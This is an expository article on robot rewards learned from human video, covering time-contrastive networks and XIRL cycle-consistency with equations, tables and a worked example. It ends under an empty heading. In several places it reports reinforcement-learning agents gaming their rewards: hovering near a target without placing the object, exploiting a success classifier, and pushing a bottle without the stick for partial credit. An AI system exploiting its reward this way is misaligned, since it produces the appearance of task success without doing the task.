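# Embodiment- and viewpoint-invariant rewards learned from human videos

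## What it means to learn a reward from video and ignore the body and the camera

A robot can learn a task by trial and error if something scores its attempts. Systems such as time-contrastive networks, XIRL, R3M and VIP compute that score from videos of people doing the task. The score is meant to track the task itself, such as whether a cup has reached the shelf, and to stay the same regardless of whose hand is in the picture or where the camera is.

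### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Researchers call this kind of trial and error *reinforcement learning*. At each step $t$ the robot observes the state of its surroundings, $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$, say a small movement of its gripper. A *reward function* then turns the situation into a number, $r_t$. The rule that picks the actions is the *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total

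$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nobody shows the robot the right action. Everything it learns about the task comes through these numbers, so a mistake in the reward function turns into a mistake in the behaviour.

The easiest reward to state is *sparse*: 1 when the task is done, 0 otherwise. But an arm that starts by moving at random will almost never finish a task, and it learns nothing from a long run of zeros. A *dense* reward gives a signal at every step, for instance by rising as the object nears its target. It helps the robot explore but is easier to exploit. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pick-and-place robot that hovers ever closer to the target region and never puts the object down.

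Writing a dense reward by hand is manageable in simulation, where the program has access to the exact position of every object. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of placing a bowl on a plate, where the reward combines a distance to the target with a success condition that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a real robot with a camera gets pixels instead of object positions. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers added sensors to get this information, using thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to sense the state of a door. Every new task needs its own version of this setup. Xu and colleagues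 point out that reward code written by a language model generally still needs exact object poses. For some goals, poses are not enough, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

Singh and colleagues instead had a user supply *goal images*, pictures of the finished task. They trained a classifier to tell finished from unfinished and used its output as the reward. A robot can exploit such a classifier by reaching states absent from the training images, which the classifier may wrongly label as successes. So their robot periodically showed the user the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether it was one. With 25 to 75 such questions per run and one to four hours of practice, the robot learned to drape cloth, shelve books and push mugs onto a coaster. Each new task still requires new examples and new questions.

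### What human video offers and what it lacks

Video of people is attractive mostly because there is so much of it. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the public supply of robot recordings at roughly 20,000 hours, while a single curated collection of human activity, HumanNet, holds a million. Robot recordings are scarcer because each one needs a robot, a trained operator and a staged scene. Fifty people spent twelve months collecting the 350 hours of the robot dataset DROID, whereas 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted cameras produced the 100,405 hours of Egocentric-100K.

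Human video leaves out most of what a robot controller needs. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the footage contains no robot commands, human hands and robot grippers differ in shape and in how they can move, human and robot recordings use different camera positions, and images alone do not determine the forces involved.

Having a robot copy a person's movements can fail when their bodies differ. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five and drop them in together, while a two-finger gripper may have to move them one at a time. The gripper then never holds five pens in the air, so no robot frame matches the part of the human video where the hand does. *Robot See, Robot Do* (Zakka and Zeng, 2022), a later account of the work, points out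 that in both cases the pens leave the table and end up in the cup. A reward based on those changes applies to both the hand and the gripper, and lets each do the task in its own way. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) traces the idea to early work that called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, transferable definition of a task".

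Copying can work. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tracked people's hands in 3D, converted the motion into the format of robot gripper trajectories, and trained a large robot model on an even mix of human and robot data. Success at tidying a spice rack in a kitchen that appeared only in the human data rose from 32% to 71%. Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour, a rule that only the human videos demonstrated, rose from 57% to 78%. But the robot data already covered picking up eggs and placing them in cartons, the model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone, and the benefit appeared only after pretraining on sufficiently varied robot data. The human videos mostly showed the model what to do. Learning a reward from video requires less up front, with no hand tracking or library of similar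 robot demonstrations, but more work later because the robot has to practise.

### Rewards that absorb the demonstrator's body

A reward transfers to a new body only if it describes the task and leaves out the demonstrator's way of moving. Inferring a reward from behaviour, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, doesn't guarantee this, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) analyses how this ambiguity affects transfer.

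They start from an older result about *reward shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The best policy does not change, because the bonus for entering a state cancels against the charge for leaving it. Someone who watches only the behaviour therefore cannot tell $r$ from $\hat r$. So far this is harmless. The trouble starts when the learned reward scores a state together with an action. Write $T(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to, which is to say the *dynamics* of this particular body in this particular world. The learned reward may then be

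$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s),$$

with the old body's dynamics baked in. Give this reward to a different body and it still pays for each action according to where that action would have taken the demonstrator.

Fu and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulated maze. During training, a wall forced the agent to go round on the left, but at test time the way round was on the right. Rewards on states and actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked. Only their method with a reward on states alone reached the goal consistently. To test a change of body, they inferred a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained it again. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3, about 41% of the 315.5 it scored with the true reward. A policy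 copied from the intact ant did not move forward and scored −58.8.

A theorem supports this. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the dynamics satisfy a technical condition on how states connect, then a learned reward that produces the right behaviour under one set of dynamics produces it under all of them. The condition on the true reward matters because restricting the learned reward to states can discard useful information. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running benchmark where nothing changed between training and test, the state-only version scored 891.9, against 1839.8 for the version that also used actions.

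There is also a theoretical reason to learn from more than one body. A single demonstrator leaves as many free numbers in the reward as there are states. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that two demonstrators who pursue the same reward under different dynamics determine it up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The proof assumes that both demonstrators behave optimally and choose from the same set of actions. A hand and a gripper don't have the same set of actions, so the result is encouraging for video but not a guarantee.

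The states in these theorems are abstract or are short lists of physical quantities. In a video, the state is given as an image that includes the demonstrator's arm. A reward computed from images alone is therefore state-only in form but can still depend on the arm or the camera angle.

### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive losses

To deal with this, most of the methods put an *encoder* between the image and the reward. An encoder is a neural network $\phi$ that turns an image into a short list of numbers, its *embedding*. The one in XIRL takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, and returns 32 numbers. Training arranges these lists so that similar situations lie close together. The embedding $g$ of a goal image, or the average over several, then serves as a *goal embedding*, and distance to it gives a reward:

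$$r(o) = -\lVert \phi(o) - g \rVert,$$

where $o$ is the robot's current camera image. This is a *goal-distance reward*. A variant, the *progress-difference reward*, pays for the fall in distance from one step to the next.

What counts as "similar" depends on the training rule, which is often a *contrastive loss*. It pulls chosen pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the common form:

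$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^+/\tau) + \sum_{k^-} \exp(q \cdot k^-/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of one image, $k^+$ that of its partner, each $k^-$ that of an image it should differ from, and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. The product $q \cdot k$ is large when two embeddings point the same way. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a single $k^-$, the loss is almost zero if $q \cdot k^+$ is 0.9 and $q \cdot k^-$ is 0.1, and about 8 if the two values are swapped. Knowledge about the task enters the loss only through the choice of pairs.

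### Invariance, and when it does no harm

Let $I(x, c)$ be the image of a scene, where $c$ is the factor to ignore (the camera position, or the body doing the work) and $x$ is everything else. The encoder is *invariant* to $c$ if

$$\phi(I(x, c)) = \phi(I(x, c')) \quad \text{for every } x, c \text{ and } c'.$$

If an embedding does not change with the body or the camera, neither does any reward computed from it. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since an encoder that returns the same 32 numbers for every image is perfectly invariant. The embedding must also separate situations that differ in the task, and the part of a contrastive loss that pushes embeddings apart is meant to do this.

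The invariance is harmless only if the true reward $R^*$ ignores the same factor, so that $R^*(x, c) = R^*(x, c')$. Suppose two scenes differ only in that factor but have true rewards of 0 and 1. Their embeddings are identical, so the learned reward is the same for both and must be off by at least a half for one of them. Further training of the reward function cannot fix this, because the embedding has already discarded the information needed to tell the scenes apart.

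Whether a task has succeeded almost never depends on the camera, since moving the camera does not take a pen out of a cup. It sometimes depends on the body. In Zakka and colleagues' task, five pens in the cup is success for any hand. In Liang and colleagues' bowl task, success also requires an open gripper, which an encoder that discards everything about the hand cannot check. Success depends even more on the body in tasks where grip or force matters.

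Xiao and colleagues trained an encoder on ordinary photographs to treat rotated copies of a picture as the same, then tested whether a simple classifier could read the rotation angle from the embedding. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy at naming the object fell from 81.0% to 79.4%. Similarly, an encoder that ignores colour is poorly equipped to tell red cars from yellow ones. A contrastive encoder can also keep information the task doesn't need, because it tends to keep whatever its paired views share. In a toy experiment in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), the paired views had only the background in common, and the encoder captured the background but little about the digit in the picture or its location.

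Designers can train for invariance explicitly, by pairing images that differ in the camera or the body and penalising differences between their embeddings, or they can train on varied data and hope that invariance emerges. Zakka and colleagues make this distinction between their own training rule, which compares frames across different bodies, and a single-camera time-contrastive network, which relies on different bodies sharing one encoder. The best evidence for the second approach comes from Kareer and colleagues. Their model had no term that aligned human with robot data, yet as its pretraining data grew more varied, the two sets of embeddings went from separate clusters to overlapping ones. Overlap in a plot is weaker than the equality in the definition, though it went along with better performance. An explicit rule is also limited, because it constrains only the pairs in the training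 set. With either approach, invariance may not hold for a new camera angle or an unfamiliar gripper.

Any reward learned this way therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Does the invariance hold? The reward should stay the same under cameras and bodies absent from training.
2. Does the reward track progress? Later frames of a successful video usually show more of the task done, so a score that merely rises with time can pass for a progress measure. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on real robot recordings and found that their step-by-step scores followed how far along the execution was more closely than the actual state of the task.
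3. What does the reward miss? An encoder that discards the body may also discard how the body did the work, and for some tasks that is part of doing them properly.

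## Ignoring the camera: time-contrastive networks

A robot arm at Google learned to open a door from videos of people opening doors, but only with the camera in a fixed place. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, ran the videos through a network already trained to classify objects in photographs, and used its internal features unchanged. An algorithm cut each video into steps so that the frames within a step had features as similar as possible. A small classifier was trained to recognise each step, and the reward was the sum of the classifiers' outputs, with each step worth up to twice as much as the one before. A person first guided the arm through a rough version of the motion, which opened the door about one time in ten. After 11 rounds of ten attempts, the arm opened the door consistently. It learned about as fast as it did when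 a motion sensor on the door supplied the reward.

The method could not handle a moving camera, a problem left to future work. A year later, *Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch et al., 2017) trained an encoder mainly to produce representations that don't change with the camera's viewpoint.

### Two phones, one event

Two people collect the training data with ordinary smartphones. In the pouring videos, one phone films from the viewpoint of the person who pours, and a second person moves the other phone freely around the scene. An app synchronizes the two recordings.

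Training works on three frames at a time. The *anchor* $x^a$ comes from one phone. The *positive* $x^p$ is the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant. The *negative* $x^n$ comes from a different moment of the same event, often only a little earlier or later, so it tends to look much like the anchor. The encoder $\phi$ must place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a margin $\alpha$. Training therefore minimises the *triplet loss*

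$$L = \max\left(0,\; \lVert \phi(x^a) - \phi(x^p) \rVert^2 - \lVert \phi(x^a) - \phi(x^n) \rVert^2 + \alpha\right),$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. If the squared distance is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.1, and training moves the embeddings until the gap reaches 0.2. An encoder that returns the same numbers for every image has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet, so ignoring everything does not pay.

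The anchor and positive frames show the same instant from different angles and distances, with different backgrounds, blur and lighting, and with different objects hidden from view. Their embeddings can match only if they leave out these differences, so pulling them together trains the encoder to discard them. The encoder also learns to discard anything visible to only one phone, even if it matters for the task.

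The anchor and negative frames show the same room, person and cups, so the encoder can push them apart only by representing what changed between them, such as the hand's position, the bottle's tilt and the amount of liquid in the cup.

The loss neither rewards nor penalizes encoding the colour of the cup, because the colour is the same from both phones and never changes during the pour. A wall clock visible to both phones would be a worse problem, because an encoder could satisfy the loss perfectly by encoding only the time it shows and learn nothing about pouring.

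The loss also never pairs a human hand with a gripper, so it explicitly trains for invariance only to the camera, not to the body. Sermanet and colleagues hypothesized that hands and grippers doing similar things would still end up with similar embeddings, because they share some function and appearance.

### The single-camera variant

Most internet video is filmed with a single camera, so Sermanet and colleagues also built a version that needs only one. The positive and negative frames both come from the same video as the anchor. The positive is within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is more than 0.4 seconds away.

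The anchor and positive now come from the same camera a fraction of a second apart, so their viewpoints are almost identical and no training pair trains the encoder to ignore the camera angle. If the camera moves during the video, its position helps distinguish the anchor from the negative, so the loss can favour encoding it.

Xue and Grauman (2023), in *Learning Fine-grained View-Invariant Representations from Unpaired Ego-Exo Videos via Temporal Alignment*, later measured the effect using videos of people breaking eggs, filmed from the cook's own viewpoint and from outside. They trained a simple classifier to identify the stage of the action from the embeddings and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. When the classifier's training data included both viewpoints, the single-camera encoder scored nearly as well as the two-camera encoder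 (56.9 against 59.9). The gap was much larger when the classifier was trained on one viewpoint and tested on the other. From the cook's view to the outside view, the single-camera encoder scored 18.6, no better than a network with random weights (18.9), while the two-camera encoder scored 48.7. In the opposite direction, the single-camera and two-camera encoders scored 35.6 and 56.9 respectively.

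### What the encoder learned from videos of pouring

Sermanet and colleagues first tested the encoder on video alone. They recorded people pouring liquids from various containers into various cups, in clips of about five seconds. They used 133 two-camera sequences for training (about 11 minutes in all), 17 for validation and 30 for testing. The training cups were clear or opaque, but the test cups were all clear so that an observer could check whether the encoder's output reflected how full they were.

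They scored each encoder on alignment and classification, both using *nearest neighbours*, the frames whose embeddings lie closest to a given frame's. For alignment, a person marked four events in every test video, such as the first contact between hand and container and the first frame with flowing liquid. The encoder then matched each frame of one video to its nearest neighbour in another, and the error was the time between that neighbour and the correct moment, as a share of the video segment's length. For classification, they used the nearest neighbour's labels to predict five attributes of the scene.

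The comparison included plain features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also included *shuffle and learn*, an earlier method that trains a network to recognise whether video frames are in the right order. All numbers are errors in percent.

| Encoder | Alignment | Five attributes, mean | Hand on container | Within pouring distance | Container angle | Liquid flowing | Cup holds liquid |
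|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 28.1 | 54.2 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 74.5 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet features | 29.8 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 71.8 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Shuffle and learn | 22.8 | 27.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
| Single-view | 25.8 | 24.3 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 41.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Multi-view, triplet loss | 18.8 | 21.4 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 34.8 | 22.7 | 31.5 |
| Multi-view, "lifted" loss | 18.0 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 27.7 |

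The ImageNet features did barely better than chance on the attributes and slightly worse than chance on alignment. The second camera helped most with alignment and the attributes involving the hand and the container.

Multi-view training did not clearly help with the liquid. On whether the receiving cup holds any, shuffle and learn had an error of 28.0%, and the multi-view encoders had 27.7%, 31.5% or 35.5%, depending on which of three contrastive losses trained them. These figures may belong to the other liquid attribute, because *Learning Actionable Representations from Visual Observations* (Dwibedi, Tompson and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, reprinted them with the two liquid headings swapped. Either way, one of the two attributes shows no clear gain. The training method may be part of the cause. A phone filming an opaque cup from the side does not capture the liquid inside, so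 training the encoder to match the two views discourages it from representing the liquid level.

Sermanet and colleagues also report that the multi-view encoder needed 15 times fewer training steps than the single-view models (47,000 against 738,000) when they used a small set of labelled videos to choose which version of each encoder to keep. When they chose without labels, the triplet version of the multi-view encoder needed more steps than the single-view one (397,000 against 266,000).

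### A reward that follows one demonstration

To turn the encoder into a reward, Sermanet and colleagues take a single video of a person doing the task, from a single camera, and embed its frames as $v_1, \dots, v_T$. While the robot works, the encoder embeds its camera image at each step $t$ as $w_t$. The reward depends on the distance $d_t = \lVert w_t - v_t \rVert$ between the robot's image and the human frame *at the same time step*:

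$$R_t = -a\,d_t^2 - b\sqrt{c + d_t^2}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are weights that the researchers set by trial, and $c$ is a small constant.

The squared term matters when the robot is far from the target, because its slope, $2a\,d_t$, grows with the distance and produces large corrections early in training. Close to the target that slope is almost zero, but the slope of the square-root term stays near $b$ until the distance shrinks to about $\sqrt{c}$, so the robot still gains from the last small improvements in its movement. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0.00001$, for example, the squared term has a slope of 4 at a distance of 2 and the square-root term a slope of 1. At a distance of 0.01, the slopes are 0.02 and about 0.95.

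A goal-distance reward compares every moment with the finished task, while the time-contrastive reward has a new target at every step. It therefore also guides the robot through the middle of the task, where the picture may look nothing like the end. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to move plates between two dish racks after a person had demonstrated the job in virtual reality with a floating gripper. Starting from random movements, the arm learned to reach for the plate, then to grasp and lift it, and finally to carry it across and put it down. This took 10 rounds of 10 attempts.

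### Pouring beads with a real robot

The main test used a real robot arm with seven joints. The encoder's training data was about one hour of multi-view video: roughly 20 minutes of people pouring, 20 minutes of people doing other things with cups and bottles, such as moving them or tipping them over, and 20 minutes of robot arms handling cups. The demonstration was one third-person video of a person pouring liquid. The robot poured orange beads, which researchers could weigh in the receiving cup after each attempt. A perfect pour was 189 g. The robot learned only from the video reward, not from the weight.

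The robot began with random movements, missed the cup and spilled a lot. With the multi-view encoder, it poured significant amounts after the first few rounds of ten attempts each, and it poured consistently well after 10 rounds. With a different human demonstration, it needed 20 rounds. Each learning curve averages four runs.

The robot failed with every other encoder, including single-view and shuffle-and-learn encoders trained on the same footage. On the video tests, the single-view encoder had been only about three points worse at naming attributes. But the robot's camera and the camera that filmed the demonstration were in different places, and the reward is a distance between their encoded images. If the encoding retains the viewpoint, part of that distance remains however well the robot pours. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that the task needs training on matched views. The evidence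 comes from one task with two demonstrations, though the gap was very large.

The success also shows that a reward can work without capturing the liquid level well. The encoder was good at detecting where the hand was and whether the container was close enough to pour, and once a tilted container is above the cup, the liquid falls in.

The encoder needed the 20 minutes of robot footage to represent human and robot pouring as similar, though the clips did not have to show successful pouring. So the reward transferred from a person to a robot whose kind of arm was already in the training footage. A robot with an unfamiliar gripper would presumably need new footage, but Sermanet and colleagues did not test whether the reward would work without it. They expected robots to need less of this footage as they learned more tasks. They also trained a separate encoder for each task.

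### The cost of following the clock

Comparing step 40 with frame 40 is fair only if the robot should match the person's timing. A robot that pours perfectly but starts two seconds late scores badly during the whole pour, and one that finishes early loses reward for being ahead of the video. Zakka and colleagues object that this comparison works poorly for tasks that different bodies do at different speeds. In their benchmark, a gripper took more than twice as long as a long stick to sweep up the same three objects.

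The earlier door-opening reward of Sermanet and colleagues was higher for later steps of the task, regardless of when they occurred. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) used a similar reward for video games. It placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one recording of a game and gave the agent 0.5 for reaching a state whose embedding was close enough to a checkpoint, as long as the agent reached the checkpoints in roughly the right order.

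Another family of rewards compares frames without fixing in advance which ones are paired. *Optimal transport* pairs all the robot's frames with all the demonstration's frames to minimize the total distance between them. It ignores order, so a robot that goes through the steps backwards can score as well as one that does them correctly. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) restores the order by allowing the robot's frame $t$ to match only demonstration frames within a few steps of $t$. If that window shrinks to zero, the method becomes the step-by-step comparison of time-contrastive networks.

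Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, measured what happens to such rewards when the timing is wrong. They took ten simulated manipulation tasks and sped up the last four fifths of each demonstration by a factor of five to ten. Robots that learned from the windowed reward then achieved on average 0.11 of the expert's score, and robots that learned from plain optimal transport 0.04. Their own reward, ORCA, achieved 0.50. It tracks a number $K_j(t)$, which is high if the robot, by step $t$, has passed through the first $j$ demonstration frames in order:

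$$K_j(t) = \max\big(p_j(t)\,K_{j-1}(t),\; K_j(t-1)\big),$$

where $p_j(t)$ is close to 1 when the robot's image at step $t$ resembles frame $j$. The robot gets credit for frame $j$ only to the extent that it has already covered the frames before it, and it can take as long as it likes.

A reward that relies on timing still helps when the demonstration's timing matches the robot's. With such demonstrations, ORCA scored 0.33 on its own and 0.57 when the robot first trained on the windowed reward. In one task the robot had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Without the first stage of training, it pushed the bottle without the stick, because its arm had earned partial credit by passing close to the stick. These experiments used general-purpose image features, and the demonstrator and robot had the same body, so they isolate the problem of timing.

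Relaxing the timing requirement also leaves the hardest part of the embodiment gap unsolved. Huey and colleagues note that their method fails if the demonstration passes through states the robot can never reach. For example, a two-finger gripper cannot reproduce a hand holding five pens at once.

### Copying poses, and cameras in new places

Sermanet and colleagues also used their encoder to make a robot mirror people's poses in real time, without a reward. They trained the encoder on multi-view video of people and of a Fetch robot, whose torso slides up and down. A small second network then learned to predict the robot's joint positions from the embedding of the robot's image. This needs no human labels because the robot records its own joint positions. At test time they fed in images of people instead, and when a person crouched, the robot lowered its torso.

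The error is the distance between predicted and correct joint positions, as a percentage of each joint's range. Random but physically possible positions gave 42.4%. Training only on the robot's images of itself gave 38.8%, and adding the time-contrastive loss lowered this to 32.1%. A network trained on 40 minutes of labor-intensive footage, in which people copied the robot while its joint positions were recorded, did worse, at 33.4%. Combining all three sources of training gave 29.5%. These are modest improvements on random positions, although a perfect score is impossible because human and robot bodies differ and people disagree about how to imitate a robot. For one joint, the sideways swing of the shoulder, the version without human labels did worse than random.

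This experiment also includes the paper's only controlled test of new camera positions. The training cameras stood at 0, 60 and 120 degrees around the person. Sermanet and colleagues tested the encoder from 30, 90 and 150 degrees, where the error was higher but still competitive. Moving the camera to about half its training distance had a similar effect. This is a fairly easy test, because two of the new angles lie between training angles and the third is only 30 degrees outside the range. It also covered only the pose network. Nobody moved the camera step by step around the pouring robot to check whether its reward stayed the same, and most controlled tests of rewards came years later.

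### What later work kept

These results are from 2017, and the loss has remained in use longer than most of the original set-up. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, names R3M, an encoder trained on everyday human video, as the main example of a time-contrastive objective that yields general-purpose features. *ManiVID-3D* (2025) uses contrastive training to separate what depends on the viewpoint from what does not, using 3D point clouds instead of 2D images.

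Dwibedi and colleagues improved time-contrastive networks by embedding several frames at once, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. With a window of 13 frames, the mean error on the five pouring attributes fell from 22.2% to 16.8%. The two liquid attributes improved most, from 35.5% to 10.2% and from 24.7% to 18.5%. Part of that gain came from a new network, which cut the 35.5% error to 14.6% even with one frame. A simulated two-legged "cheetah" also learned to walk using only the embedding as input. It scored 360.5, against 146.1 with raw pixels and 390.2 with its exact joint positions and speeds.

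Other tests exposed limits in the loss itself. In *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained with it on images from one camera in front of a robot and another on its wrist, and robots that relied on the embedding failed most of their simulated tasks. The wrist camera's images all look alike once the gripper holds an object, and Seo and colleagues found that the embeddings collapsed when the negatives were this similar. The method worked somewhat better when the viewpoints resembled one another. They also object that matching two views assumes both contain much the same information, whereas people add a wrist camera to show what the front camera cannot.

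The negatives also cause problems in repetitive tasks. Xue and Grauman point out that a person who repeats a movement produces nearly identical frames at different times, and the loss pushes them apart as though they showed different stages of the task. Someone stirring a pot would produce hundreds of such pairs.

The biggest practical obstacle to multi-view training was that it needs two synchronised recordings of the same event. Xue and Grauman could use only one of the four sets of videos they assembled to train the two-camera version. Their own method instead lines up separate recordings of the same action, made by different people in different places, and trains the encoder on the result. On the egg-breaking videos, it scored 57.4 and 71.7 across viewpoints without using the synchronisation, against 48.7 and 56.9 for the two-camera encoder.

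## Ignoring the body: aligning videos in time with XIRL

*Temporal cycle-consistency*, an older method than Xue and Grauman's, uses the alignment of videos as its training signal. In *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019), Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues used it to train an encoder on videos of different people performing the same action, without labels or synchronised cameras. Two years later, Zakka and colleagues applied the method to videos of different bodies and built a reward on the resulting encoder. They called this XIRL, for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning.

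The encoder has to do more than recognise the action. *Video Understanding Using Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, 2019) gives the example of a robot filling a cup. To predict when the water will overflow, the encoder must follow the water level frame by frame, because knowing that the video shows pouring does not help.

### From one video to another and back

Suppose we have two videos, A and B, of people pouring a drink. The encoder turns their frames into embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and $b_1, \dots, b_M$. For frame $i$ of A, we find the frame of B with the nearest embedding, then the frame of A nearest to that one. If we end up back at frame $i$, the frame is *cycle-consistent*.

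Suppose frame $i$ of video A shows a hand first touching a bottle. An encoder that represents the stage of the pour will match it to the same moment in video B, despite a different bottle and a slower person, and then match that moment back to frame $i$. If the encoder mostly represents the colour of the person's sleeve, it will match frame $i$ to an arbitrary frame of B, and the match back could be any frame of A. Nobody has to label the correct match, because the match back should always be the starting frame.

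Simply counting successful trips does not work as a training signal. A tiny change to the encoder rarely changes which frame is nearest, so the count stays flat and training gets no direction. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore replaced the nearest frame with a *soft nearest neighbour*, a weighted average of all of B's embeddings in which closer ones count for more:

$$\tilde b = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j\, b_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\lVert a_i - b_j \rVert^2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{-\lVert a_i - b_k \rVert^2}}.$$

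The return trip gives each frame $k$ of A a probability of being the landing place, and these probabilities give an expected landing position $\mu$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde b - a_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\lVert \tilde b - a_j \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \beta_k\, k.$$

The loss for frame $i$ is the squared miss,

$$L_i = (i - \mu)^2,$$

and training lowers its average over many frames and many pairs of videos. Landing one frame away costs little, and landing at the other end of the video costs a lot.

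Dwibedi and colleagues tried three versions of the loss on pouring videos. The first treats the return as a classification problem and scores only the probability of landing exactly on frame $i$. The second is the squared miss above. The third divides the squared miss by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the landing probabilities and adds a penalty, $\lambda \log \sigma$, for spreading them out. They judged the embeddings by how well a simple classifier could identify the phase of the pour, and by Kendall's tau, which takes pairs of frames from one video and checks whether their nearest neighbours in another video come in the same order. Kendall's tau runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfectly aligned).

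| Loss | Phase accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Squared miss | 86.2% | 0.61 |
| Classification | 88.1% | 0.67 |
| Squared miss with variance | 91.8% | 0.85 |

XIRL uses the plain squared error, the weakest of the three in this test. But it divides the frame numbers by the length of the video, so that each error is measured as a fraction of the video and long videos do not dominate the loss.

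### A worked example with a missing stage

Suppose the encoder returns a single number per frame. Video A has three frames with embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and video B has two, with embeddings 0 and 2. B has no frame matching A's middle frame, perhaps because the person in B skipped a step.

Start from A's first frame. Its squared distances to B's frames are 0 and 4, so the weights are $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$ and 0.018, and the soft neighbour is $0.018 \times 2 = 0.036$. The squared distances from 0.036 back to A's frames are 0.001, 0.929 and 3.857. They give landing probabilities of 0.706, 0.279 and 0.015, so the expected position is

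$$\mu = 0.706 \times 1 + 0.279 \times 2 + 0.015 \times 3 = 1.31,$$

and the loss is $(1 - 1.31)^2 \approx 0.10$.

When we start from the middle frame, both frames of B are at distance 1, so the weights are one half each and the soft neighbour is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, which is where we started. The landing probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, so the expected position is 2 and the loss is zero.

| Start in A | Soft neighbour in B | Expected landing position | Loss |
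|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, embedding 0 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Frame 2, embedding 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Frame 3, embedding 2 | 1.96 | 2.69 | 0.10 |

The middle frame of A has zero loss even though it has no counterpart in B, while the first and last frames have exact counterparts and nonzero losses. A hard nearest neighbour gives the opposite result, because the first and last frames return to themselves while the middle frame goes to one end of B and comes back to one end of A. The soft version hides the gap because an average of two frames can fall where no frame exists. If B did contain a frame with embedding 1, the middle frame's soft neighbour would still be 1 and its loss would still be zero. Dividing by the variance would not help, since the landing probabilities are also the same with or without that frame. Trips that start in B have losses of about 0.003, so they do not expose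 the gap.

The loss checks one frame's round trip between videos A and B at a time. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) describes this rule as a soft constraint on individual matches between frames. The loss does not limit how many frames of B can match a single stage of A.

A gap shows up more clearly in the loss when the weights react more sharply to distance. Zakka and colleagues divided the squared distances by a temperature of 0.1. If A's middle embedding is 0.9 instead of 1, its loss is only about 0.03 without the temperature, but about 1 with it, because the temperature makes the soft neighbour jump to B's first frame. However, XIRL does not fix the size of its embeddings, so the encoder can undo this effect by shrinking them all to about a third of their size.

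The rule prevents one kind of failure, in which the encoder returns the same number for every frame. Every trip then ends at the middle of the video, so A's frames have losses of 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.67, compared with 0.06 in the example.

### How the rule handles the body

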